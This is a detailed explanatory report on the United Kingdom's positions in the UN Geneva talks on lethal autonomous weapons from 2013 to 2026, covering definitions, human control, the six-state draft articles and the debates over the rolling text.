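# UK statements and proposals in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

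## What are the Geneva talks, and what did the UK argue in their first years?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are meetings in which governments discuss whether and how international law should restrict weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Official papers use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the United Kingdom has taken part from the start. They have produced principles, reports and drafts but no treaty, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference closed on 21 November 2026 without deciding to negotiate one.

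### The convention and its rules

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any of the convention's parties (128 states in November 2026) may propose a new protocol. The parties must then agree to negotiate, settle a text and adopt it. Each government then decides whether to be bound, and the protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has consented.

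Most of the dispute in Geneva has been over whether to agree a negotiating mandate, which is a decision by the parties to negotiate a text. Without one, diplomats can talk and even draft while leaving open whether the result will bind anyone. Many who want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Article 36 (2020), a British disarmament group, put an early version to the talks that would ban certain configurations and oblige states to keep meaningful human control over everything else.

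The parties decide by consensus, so a single objecting nation can block a proposal, as Angela Kane, formerly the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, pointed out in 2018. The rule favours governments that are content with existing law, because they can block a treaty without allies. Governments that want a treaty can instead negotiate one outside the CCW with other willing states, as happened with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions a decade later. The UK disliked that route too. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, reviewed British statements up to early 2020 in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response* (Moyes, 2020). He found the UK maintaining that a treaty made without certain militarised states would be unwelcome even if it were possible.

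### From informal meetings to the expert group

France chaired the first informal meeting, held over four days in May 2014. As Kane recalled, few governments had a policy on the subject by then, and many came with questions. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second, from 13 to 17 April 2015. Its mandate, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. At the third meeting, in April 2016, the participants recommended a formal body, a Group of Governmental Experts, which the Fifth Review Conference approved that December. Money then ran short, and the group did not meet until November 2017. UNA-UK, a British charity that campaigns on UN matters, lamented the delay at the time.

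The change of status gave the talks a regular place and a duty to report, but it also brought the consensus rule. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), numbered CCW/GGE.1/2018/3, shows how that rule worked. The group met for ten days in April and August 2018 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Other delegations preferred a political declaration or practical work on applying existing law, and one view was that no further legal measures were needed. The group recommended another ten days of discussion.

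In November 2019 the CCW's parties adopted 11 Guiding Principles, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, treat as the main product of that year. The parties also set aside 20 days over 2020 and 2021 for the group to prepare recommendations on a "normative and operational framework" for the Sixth Review Conference. The pandemic disrupted this schedule. Delegates from 56 of the then 125 parties joined the session of 21 to 25 September 2020, many of them remotely, according to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021).

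### Existing law as the answer

The UK took its position before the talks began. In May 2013, when the UN Human Rights Council debated a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" by its special rapporteur Christof Heyns, the UK said that existing rules were sufficient and that it did not support an international ban. Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013) described the British delegation as isolated.

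A Foreign Office spokesperson gave the best-known version of the argument in the week of the April 2015 meeting. In *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN*, written for The Independent, Hooton (2015) quoted the spokesperson as telling the Guardian that "at present" the UK did "not see the need for a prohibition on the use of Laws", because "international humanitarian law already provides sufficient regulation for this area". This did not rule out a later prohibition. The spokesperson added that the UK was not developing such weapons.

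International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. None of these rules mentions autonomy, and in the UK's view none needs to. States apply the rules to a particular weapon through a weapon review, the legal check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires before a state fields a new weapon. The review should identify any weapon that could not be used within the rules.

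The UK government held a conference on methods for reviewing weapons in September 2015, published information on its own review process in March 2016 and planned another conference for October 2016. *Autonomous weapons systems*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), records that British diplomats stressed the duty to review new weapons at the April 2016 meeting. A month later, the Foreign Office replied to a letter from campaigners, and the first reason it gave for opposing a new treaty was that existing law was sufficient. Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016) reproduces the reply.

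Critics replied that a review leaves the decision with the state that wants the weapon. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* made this objection in April 2016 and added that the UK had taken a similar line in the early stages of international work on incendiary weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The group also thought the UK was the only state to have explicitly ruled out new law. By August 2018, UNA-UK was listing France, Israel, Russia and the United States alongside the UK as states that considered current law sufficient.

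### "Higher-level intent"

British ministers coupled the argument about law with an assurance that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". Digital Watch's *United Kingdom* quotes this from Ministry of Defence doctrine. What the assurance ruled out depended on which weapons counted as autonomous.

The ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Very similar wording appears, without a country's name, among the characterisations that the expert group collected in 2018. In that version, the system also decides for itself what to do and does not need human oversight or control, though people may still provide it. The ministry classed systems that could not understand intent as automated, a label that Army Technology reported it reserved for systems that follow programmed rules.

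Some warships carry guns that defend them against missiles at close range. The radar detects an incoming object, the computer checks its speed and course against parameters that people have set in advance, and the gun fires. In automatic mode, no sailor picks the target. The gun therefore meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, "a weapon system that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention", which ICRC adviser Georgia Hinds later gave to a Lords committee in evidence published by UK Parliament. The British definition excludes the gun because it has no understanding of anyone's intent.

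Such a gun can reasonably be treated leniently because it follows known rules, in a small area, against objects that are rarely anything but missiles. But the British definition did not depend on any of those features. A rule-following weapon that searched a large area for hours, and might encounter civilians there, would also have fallen outside it. Article 36 had made a related complaint about Taranis, an experimental British stealth drone that the ministry and the manufacturer BAE Systems were using to test autonomous functions, including locating and engaging targets. The UK could continue this kind of work without breaking the literal terms of its promise.

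In its April 2018 report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition of autonomous weapons "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's and wanted it realigned within eight months. Article 36 noted this with approval in *Lords AI committee*. According to PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’*, the committee also found the UK at odds with most other NATO members, including the United States, and warned of a "semantic haze".

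The government did not change its definition. In a written answer carried by the website Parallel Parliament, it quoted the recommendation and said that the expert group had yet to reach consensus on a definition. In a Lords debate on 19 November 2018, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Lord Browne complained that ministers meant to keep their own wording while they waited for the experts, who he said had had ample time. The government's reply was consistent with what the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2017) had told campaigners the previous December, that the group's proper task was to settle working definitions of LAWS and of meaningful human control. It was also rather circular, because the group worked by consensus and the UK, as a member, could block the agreement its government was waiting for. Article 36's *Shifting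 definitions* (2018) did find "some welcome flexibility" in a separate Ministry of Defence concept note on human-machine teaming, and credited pressure from Parliament and civil society.

### Human control from drawing board to battlefield

While the definition did not change, British diplomats did more useful work on the question of where in a weapon's life people control it. The UK submitted a working paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, for the August 2018 session, and the group's report lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.8. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows that some papers from that session also circulated under a GGE.2 series, so one paper can appear under two numbers.

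The paper's subtitle promises a British perspective on human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles", which already places some of that control well before any battle. The group as a whole was thinking along the same lines. Its chair had drawn up a slide of the points at which people and machine meet, and the United Nations report sets out what delegations thought people should do at each:

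- **Before development**, governments make national policy and decide what to procure.
- **In research and development**, programmers write and train the software, and engineers build in the means for an operator to intervene. Some delegations placed weapon reviews here.
- **In testing, evaluation and certification**, the state demonstrates that its forces can use the weapon lawfully, across all the likely or intended scenarios.
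- **In deployment**, the armed forces train operators, and commanders frame the mission and decide when and where to use force. Delegations also wanted a communication link to the weapon, if only an intermittent one.
- **In use**, personnel activate the weapon, monitor it and, where they can, abort.
- **After use**, they assess what happened.

The UK has kept this approach. In 2023 it told the expert group that its own accountability measures ran from first concept to the decision to deploy.

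Some delegations argued in 2018 that spreading control over many stages does not dilute responsibility, since somebody is accountable at each. That is plausible for blame, but it does not establish control over a particular attack. An engineer who sets a weapon's limits years in advance shapes what it can do but cannot know who will be standing near the target. If the engineer's choices count as human control, a weapon might be considered under human control even though nobody makes a judgement at the time of the attack.

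Moyes found in British statements the view that people can exert control over a system by limiting what kinds of target it may strike, where and for how long it operates, and how many times it may apply force. According to the statements, operators also had to be able to understand how the system worked, and the right mix of limits would depend on the context. Moyes thought these ideas were good and close to Article 36's own thinking, but that the UK made them hard for other states to take up because it always combined them with the claim that no new law was needed.

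### The Guiding Principles and the papers of 2020

In 2018, the expert group had affirmed ten of the 11 Guiding Principles, which are not legally binding. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. States must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. Other principles cover hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation, risk assessment during design, and the possible use of the technology to uphold the law. Three more oppose describing the machines as if they were people, protect peaceful research, and endorse the CCW as the place to deal with the issue. The principle added in 2019, on human-machine interaction, became principle (c).

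The UK supported the principles and wanted states to put them into practice. It was among the states that submitted their views before the September 2020 session, according to Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). The chair summarised those views in CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.7. In its commentary, which the UN archive files under 1 September 2020, the UK singled out human control as central and as an area where states could make progress. It also proposed involving industry more in the discussions.

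*The human role in autonomous warfare*, a British expert paper of the same year, gave reasons for keeping people in charge. Two of them were "assigning responsibility and preserving dignity", the second a moral consideration that goes beyond legal compliance. The paper also predicted "humanitarian benefits" from automating some targeting tasks. The government still considered the existing regulatory framework "more than sufficient" and proposed a "compendium of good practice", an idea that reappeared in the joint texts of 2022 and 2023.

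Those quotations come from a letter that the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) sent to the defence secretary on 20 November. The signatories, including Moyes, welcomed the paper but worried that the UK's account of control relied too heavily on research and development, and they asked for evidence that autonomy would spare civilians. They also wanted positive obligations to control where and for how long a system operates and what it may target. Moyes had found much the same limits in the UK's own statements eight months earlier. The two sides were therefore closer on what control consists of than on its legal status, since the UK described good ways of complying with the law while the campaigners wanted rules binding on every state.

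The letter also quoted General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, who had told Sky News on 8 November that Britain might one day have "an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots". The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied in January that its policy had not changed, that British weapons would always operate under human control, and that human-machine interaction should be a key focus in Geneva.

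Ministers had changed their wording by the end of that year. On 1 November 2021 the defence minister Baroness Goldie told the Lords that the UK used no system that applies lethal force without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording does not depend on what a machine understands, so it can apply to the guns and drones that the old definition left out. It also lets the government judge what is appropriate in each context. The Sixth Review Conference opened the following month, but states that had hoped for a negotiating mandate there did not get one.

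## What did the UK and its partners propose in 2022 and 2023?

The Sixth Review Conference instructed the expert group to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus, but did not give it a negotiating mandate. The UK submitted two texts to the group in 2022, one of its own and one written with five allies, and the same six states submitted a third in 2023. None of the texts would have created a new legal obligation, but they became more definite, moving from an outline made up largely of questions to a set of articles with prohibitions.

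### A manual on the existing law

The UK alone wrote the first text, a *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) numbered CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.1. It proposed that the group write a manual containing "an authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, together with agreed best practice. The UN's formal copy is dated 8 August 2022, although the group met in March and July.

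British diplomats named three models: the Montreux Document of 2008, on private military companies; the Tallinn Manual, on cyber operations; and the San Remo Manual, on war at sea. None of them binds states, because states never consented to be bound by them. States drew up the Montreux Document but wrote into it that it was not legally binding. Independent experts wrote the other two in a personal capacity and had no power to commit any government. Many of the rules restated in the three texts do bind states, but only through the treaties and customary law those rules come from.

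The British manual would have been closest to Montreux, since the expert group was to own and complete it. The UK suggested that volunteers from member states might draft it in sub-groups. It also suggested a panel of 15 to 20 independent specialists, whose findings the group could use or ignore. Where states could not agree, the manual could set out their different methods of good practice. This was a practical way to deal with the consensus rule, but a manual with several answers to the hard questions would have been less authoritative.

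The outline had eight headings, most of them stages in a weapon's life taken from the chair's 2018 slide. Under each, the UK listed questions for the group to settle, such as what failure rate in testing is acceptable, whether a weapon that uses machine learning needs a second weapon review, and where human control must be present. The UK also wanted ethical concerns handled stage by stage, so that ethics did not become "an intangible catch-all". It did not answer the questions itself, but its short statements of the law were firmer. It wrote that distinguishing civilians from combatants requires the ability to "observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement", and that deploying a system without regard to this is unlawful. It also wrote that the people planning an attack may use an autonomous system to help them take precautions, but cannot pass the obligation on to it.

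The group never commissioned the manual. Its July session ended without agreement on substance after Russia "effectively vetoed any progress", as Article 36 reported in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022).

### Principles and good practices

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States sponsored the second text, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), numbered WP.2. According to Reaching Critical Will (2022), a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, the United States submitted it on behalf of the other five. Delegates were discussing it by June.

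The proposal's stated purpose was to strengthen the implementation of existing law, promote responsible behaviour and provide a basis for further work. Parties to the CCW would "affirm" the principles and declare that they "intend to" put them into effect "as appropriate" at home. They would share their experience voluntarily.

The sponsors described autonomy as a spectrum and did not define an autonomous weapon. They treated the role of autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target as an essential characteristic. They wrote that the principles would matter most where an operator relies on the system to select and engage targets without having identified a specific target before activating it. They did not include the Ministry of Defence's old test of whether a machine could understand "higher-level intent".

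The paper's good practices were more useful than its principles, most of which came from the 11 Guiding Principles and the group's earlier reports. The sponsors listed 12 good practices for human-machine interaction, including testing in realistic conditions, understandable controls, training and the investigation of incidents. In a separate chapter on weapon reviews, they said a reviewer should understand what the weapon can do and how the armed forces plan to use it, and should advise on practical steps that would help them stay within the law.

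The paper also covered "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on civilians or on the wrong military target. To reduce the risk, states could limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation, or build in a self-destruct mechanism. They could also counter automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily. British campaigners had asked the defence secretary for similar limits in 2020, but as obligations rather than options. Minor (2023), in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, told a Lords committee on behalf of Article 36 that the UK's recent contributions on unintended engagements and human-machine interaction were useful and could provide a basis for regulation.

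The July deadlock also blocked this text. The group did adopt a report, and Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work* (2022) highlights the report's statement that a state bears international responsibility for every wrongful act involving these weapons. The joint paper contains almost the same sentence, but no government had seriously disputed the point.

### The draft articles of 2023

The same six states then rewrote their principles as *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The version numbered CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.1, dated 13 March 2023, has a preamble, seven articles and three annexes.

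This time the sponsors defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets "with lethal force" without further input from its operator. The definition covers rule-following weapons that the old British definition left out. Minor thought it broadly right but objected to "lethal", because death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The sponsors limited the definition to the draft articles, so the UK did not have to adopt it at home.

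Article 1 contains the prohibitions. It begins with the existing ban on using any weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or is otherwise incapable of lawful use. To keep such weapons from appearing, states must not design an autonomous weapon to:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage;
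- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible.

It is hard to think of a weapon that the third prohibition would cover. The sponsors also annexed the group's conclusion that humans remain accountable at all times for decisions on the use of force. If that is correct, no weapon's design can remove their responsibility.

Article 1 also requires developers to ensure that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects as the law demands in the circumstances of use. Rigorous testing and weapon reviews should support this. Reviewers should assess, among other things, whether forces could use the weapon consistently with distinction and proportionality. Developers should also consider the 2022 paper's limits on targets, time, area and scale.

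The next four articles concern use. Article 2 allows combatants to rely on autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Article 3 requires commanders and operators to intend to strike military objectives, or to deny the enemy access to a location that is itself a military objective. The weapon must perform with "adequate reliability" in the circumstances.

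Article 4 forbids an attack if the commander judges that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In making that judgement, the commander should consider the civilians and military targets likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating, the weapon's performance, the danger its strikes pose, the precautions taken and the expected military benefit. Under Article 5, commanders and planners are to assess which precautions are feasible, such as changing the place or time of the attack, giving warnings, monitoring the weapon or choosing a different munition. They may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution, where it would endanger civilians less than the alternatives.

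Article 6 covers accountability. Under it, a state should deploy these weapons only if it trains its forces in the law, can hold them to account under domestic law, keeps a responsible chain of human command, and has ways to report, investigate and act on possible violations. The state should also provide understandable controls, guidance, suitable rules of engagement and training on the weapon's limitations.

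The 2023 paper added the due diligence rule, the reliability requirement and the list of matters for a commander to weigh. It also added civilian objects to the first design prohibition, which in 2022 had mentioned only attacks on the civilian population. The sponsors reduced the chapter on weapon reviews to a single item under Article 1 and put the group's older conclusions in an annex. They also moved the material on hacking and proliferation to the annexes and dropped the pledge to implement the text and share experience.

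The draft is not a proposed treaty, although the word "articles" and the frequent "must" suggest one. Lawyers also use this form for other texts, such as the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The draft has no clauses on ratification or entry into force, and under Article 7 the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Because Article 7 leaves existing obligations in place, a state could adopt every measure in the text and still carry out an unlawful attack. This contradicts the Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, which takes the draft to mean that use is lawful as long as the state has taken effective measures against violations.

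The sponsors presented the work as compatible with a later treaty. On 2 March 2023 the US State Department (2023) told the news site Breaking Defense that it was not the right time to negotiate a treaty, but that states wanting one should support the joint proposal as "an intermediate step". Canada argued in Geneva that guidelines did not exclude a binding instrument later, once states had agreed on definitions. Acheson (2023) replied in *Taking on the War-Builders* that certain states had deliberately prolonged the search for definitions to prevent legal rules.

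### Two munitions under the draft articles

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives onto it. Suppose a navy launches one over open sea to spend two hours hunting the air-defence radars of enemy warships, and an army launches another to hunt fighters on foot in a city. No operator picks the individual target in either case, so both munitions meet the definition.

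Article 1 does not ban the naval munition. Its designers have programmed it to recognise the emissions of particular military radars, and an enemy warship is a lawful target. During development, they should test whether it confuses those emissions with the navigation radars of merchant ships. The commander does not need to know which warship it will hit, because Article 3 allows an intention to strike "potential targets", but the munition must be reliable enough for those waters. The commander must also weigh the civilian traffic and might move the search area away from a ferry route. Within national orders, the commander still sets the size of the area and the two-hour period, and decides whether to monitor the munition. This is close to current practice. The ICRC (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are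 no civilians.

If the army's engineers designed the munition to kill civilians, Article 1 bans it outright. If it instead dives at any human-shaped source of heat, it cannot distinguish a fighter from a passer-by, so using it in an inhabited city would breach Article 3. But the design prohibitions are aimed at weapons that could never be used lawfully. A government could therefore argue that it may build and stockpile this one, because using it against a trench held only by active soldiers would be lawful.

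A more discriminating version might attack only people carrying rifles, and Article 1 would not ban it either. Police officers carry rifles too, and a wounded fighter may still be holding one. The commander would have to judge whether the munition could tell the difference reliably enough, and the sponsors give no figure for "adequate". The commander must not go ahead if they conclude that civilian harm would be excessive, and must consider what precautions are feasible, such as a warning or a smaller warhead. But the articles set no maximum for how long the munition may search or how many people it may attack, and do not require anyone to confirm a target before it dives.

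The ICRC would decide the two cases by what the weapon targets. It has called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, which would rule out all these versions of the city munition. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as warships, so the naval munition could meet that requirement.

### Does restating the law add anything?

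In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (2023), Article 36 accepted that one could call the joint paper a two-tier text, but found that it added little clarity about which weapons the sponsors would prohibit, "beyond assertions of existing legal obligations". In *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* (2023), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots saw valuable safeguards in the revised proposal but regretted that it avoided any commitment to new binding rules.

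The objection describes Article 1 largely correctly, and the sponsors conceded this in Article 7. But they did move the existing rules from the use of a weapon to its design, so engineers can act on them before the weapon is ready. Even so, the only weapons Article 1 clearly excludes are ones that no army could openly seek.

The sponsors argued that restating the law would improve compliance because states would know what it required. The United Kingdom told the group in 2023 that there was "no gap" in the law's application to autonomous weapons, and that the joint proposal showed how much clarity states could gain by examining the law's principles against the characteristics of these systems. It said more work of this kind would ensure that no state was "left behind" in understanding the rules. It added that a ban based on today's understanding of the technology would not survive rapid development.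 The United States argued similarly in a 2024 submission to the UN, urging states to set out specifically how the rules apply. The UK could consistently say that the law had no gap and that it needed clarifying, since a rule can apply to a weapon while its implications remain unsettled. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that how the rules apply to autonomous weapons was in some respects "unclear or disputed", and that a deeper understanding would help to promote respect for them.

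At the March 2023 session, Israel argued that international humanitarian law does not require human control over weapons at all, as Acheson reported. The UK had written a year earlier that distinction requires situational judgement. Governments that agreed existing law was enough could therefore disagree about one of its most important requirements, which was evidence that the law needed spelling out. The draft articles do little to settle that disagreement. They omit "context-appropriate human involvement", the phrase British ministers had adopted in 2021, and the statement that human judgement is essential appears only in an annex of past conclusions.

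Clarifying existing law also cannot add limits that the law does not contain. As Minor pointed out, existing law gives no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how large an area it may cover, and autonomous weapons can extend both. Palestine argued in Geneva that predictability, explainability and traceability, which nearly every delegation considered important, are not codified either. The draft articles list time and area as matters to consider but leave the limits to each state. The UK's warning about outdated bans does not fully answer this point, because a limit on the duration of an attack, or a ban on targeting people, need not mention any particular technology.

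In May 2023 the expert group agreed a report that the ICRC (2023) described as "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations", including limits on targets, duration, area and scale. The ICRC thought it could form the basis of new rules but wanted more specific ones. In *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, Acheson (2023) judged that the report fell "far short" of what the risks required. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft elements that a later chair circulated, also includes the sponsors' suggestion of self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms.

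The group did not adopt the articles themselves, but the sponsors kept resubmitting them, and more states joined as sponsors. UNODA lists Poland as a seventh sponsor of the second revision in 2023. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Czechia became the 11th sponsor in 2025.

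## What does UK support for prohibitions and regulations amount to?

The UK has supported combining prohibitions with regulations since at least March 2023, when it co-sponsored the draft articles. Their full title includes the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". The United States described the articles as following the "two-tier approach" in its May 2024 entry in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General that collects governments' views (A/79/88). The UK's own entry does not use that phrase, and neither do the papers it submitted to the CCW's annual meetings in November 2024 and November 2025. The UK therefore endorsed the approach only by implication, and only in the form set out in the draft articles.

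### What the first tier would prohibit

Supporters of a two-tier approach disagree about which weapons to prohibit. The draft articles take the narrowest position, prohibiting what existing law already forbids. As the United States explained to the Secretary-General, humanitarian law distinguishes weapons that are unlawful by nature from weapons whose use it regulates, and the articles make the same distinction.

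In August 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden made a different proposal. Their *Working paper* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.7) would have states outlaw weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate the rest by keeping "appropriate human control" throughout a weapon's life. Commanders and operators would have to understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. They would set limits in space and time, approve any substantial change to the mission and, where technically feasible, be able to switch the weapon off.

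The word "completely" makes the ban narrow. A commander who launches a munition and chooses its search area has exercised some control, so the ban would not cover that munition. The seven states also presented the ban as a consequence of existing law, reasoning that a weapon completely outside human control could not be used lawfully. The UK could accept that argument without conceding any gap in the law. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version of the rolling text would have gone further and prohibited using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". That would also cover a weapon under some control but not enough.

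The Red Cross and campaign groups want to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would apply however well a weapon performed. The Holy See and Sri Lanka supported this ban in August 2026. One practical reason for dealing with these weapons separately is that biases in their design could lead to discrimination against individuals or groups (Article 36, 2025). Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

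The UK's legal position fits the narrowest version of support for prohibitions and regulations. It repeated its "no gap" argument to the Secretary-General and did not propose a ban on targeting people. But its policy goes further. It opposed the creation and use of weapons without appropriate human involvement and wrote that "No State should develop or deploy such systems." The seven European states wanted to outlaw nearly the same systems, but the UK wanted to prevent them through "norms and standards".

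That combination is hard to defend. If a weapon without appropriate human involvement would always break existing law, a written ban would not restrict the UK any further. If such a weapon could sometimes be lawful, existing law permits something that the UK thinks no state should build. The UK could reply that the right degree of involvement varies too much for a treaty to define, but the seven states had already suggested limits that could vary with the situation. Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* (2024) repeated the group's complaint that the UK contributed constructively on the substance but considered new law unnecessary.

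### Involvement and control

In 2022, the Ministry of Defence made "context-appropriate human involvement" part of its policy on artificial intelligence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry was still working out what the phrase meant that September, when Goldie told Parliament in a written answer, *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), that officials were considering "further elaboration" of the concept.

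In the full version of its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the UK explained that qualified and experienced people must use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what a system does, at many points between its design and its use. When and how they do so, it said, depends on the purpose of the attack, the surroundings, the likely threats, the time available and the risk that the system will misbehave.

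Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which requires that people's part in an attack makes a difference, not just that they take part, as "involvement" does. An operator who must press a key before a weapon fires but gives no thought to the consequences, a case Palestine described to the Secretary-General, is involved in the attack but hardly controls it.

The UK closed much of this gap. It wrote that human involvement "must result in meaningful human control". On this point it was closer to the campaigners than to the United States, its main co-sponsor, which told the Secretary-General that it did not use the term in its own policies and that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties.

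The UK's position leaves each government largely free to decide how much human control is enough. The UK judges control by whether it satisfies "our policies, ethical principles and obligations" under humanitarian law, and another state may have looser policies. The UK set no minimum, such as a maximum search time or a duty to be able to recall a weapon. It promises not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, but it redefined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A weapon that chooses its own targets is not "fully autonomous" under this definition if the UK thinks people are sufficiently involved.

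### British comments on the rolling text

For 2024 to 2026, the expert group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals in a rolling text, which he introduced in the second session of 2024 and kept revising. The UK's written comments were friendly but general. The United Kingdom's *Working Paper* (2024) names the definition of autonomous weapons and the application of humanitarian law as key issues. The United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025) calls the rolling text "the best opportunity for this group to fulfill its mandate", but neither paper proposes an amendment.

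British remarks from 2026 come from transcripts that the UN makes by automatic speech recognition and does not treat as official records. In one of them, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate ends the March session by asking the chair, Robert in den Bosch, to look at the next version of the text "in a sort of conceptual manner". The UK became more specific in the final session, which opened on 31 August.

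The first subject was the draft's definition, which covered combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It excluded any weapon for which the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations machine transcript for 31 August, Brazil saw a loophole in this exclusion because a munition sent after a particular target might search for hours or days while conditions around the target changed. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement.

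In den Bosch tried the wording "the moment of engagement". The UK suggested "circumstances" instead because attackers cannot always fix the exact moment in advance, as Norway recalled in the United Nations machine transcript for 1 September. Brazil accepted the change, and Canada, Denmark, Greece and Norway supported it. Israel replied that what matters is who chooses the target. Singapore objected that commanders can anticipate circumstances but cannot determine them. Singapore's objection to the verb was reasonable, but the British wording would have kept more weapons within the definition. Without the amendment, for example, a munition that a navy sends to search for one particular frigate for two days would fall outside the definition as soon as the commander named the frigate.

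The UK also wanted to keep the word "can", so that the definition would depend on a weapon's capabilities. India and Israel had preferred "designed to", which Switzerland warned would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

The UK's position on the word "lethal" was less helpful to states that wanted a broad definition. India, Israel and the United States wanted the definition to refer to weapons that engage a target "with lethal force", a phrase from the 2023 draft articles. Russia preferred "causing death to a person", which would leave out attacks that only damage infrastructure. Norway objected to basing the definition on effects, because nobody could then classify a weapon until it had been fired. France and Austria said that lethality was not a concept in humanitarian law, and Belgium feared that "lethal force" would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal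 weapons.

According to Japan, the UK explained that "with lethal force" would not limit the definition to weapons whose use results in death. A companion paragraph supported this reading by keeping a weapon within the definition even if it only injured people or damaged objects. But if the phrase excluded nothing, it is hard to see why it was needed. Canada, another sponsor of the draft articles, preferred a Swiss suggestion to write "with force".

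### "Control and human judgment"

Earlier drafts called for "human judgment and control". On 11 August, in den Bosch suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgment", because some delegations found the original ambiguous. The British delegate supported the change on 31 August, saying that "it is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human", and that states put measures in place to control their systems and ensure respect for the law. In the UK's view, the new order better reflected "the manner in which the law interacts with these systems".

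The word order matters because "human" can describe both nouns in the original phrase but only "judgement" in the new one, which allows for control by technical means. The United States argued that weapons had contained automated measures of control for decades. For example, a commander may judge that a search area is acceptable, while software controls the munition by keeping it inside that area.

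Portugal worried that states might read the new phrase as allowing control with no human in the loop, and Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" applied to both nouns. Ireland was willing to work with the reversal if people kept "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". In the example, the commander would need a way to act if a ferry strayed into the search area. Without this condition, Ireland argued, a single decision before activation could substitute for human judgement indefinitely.

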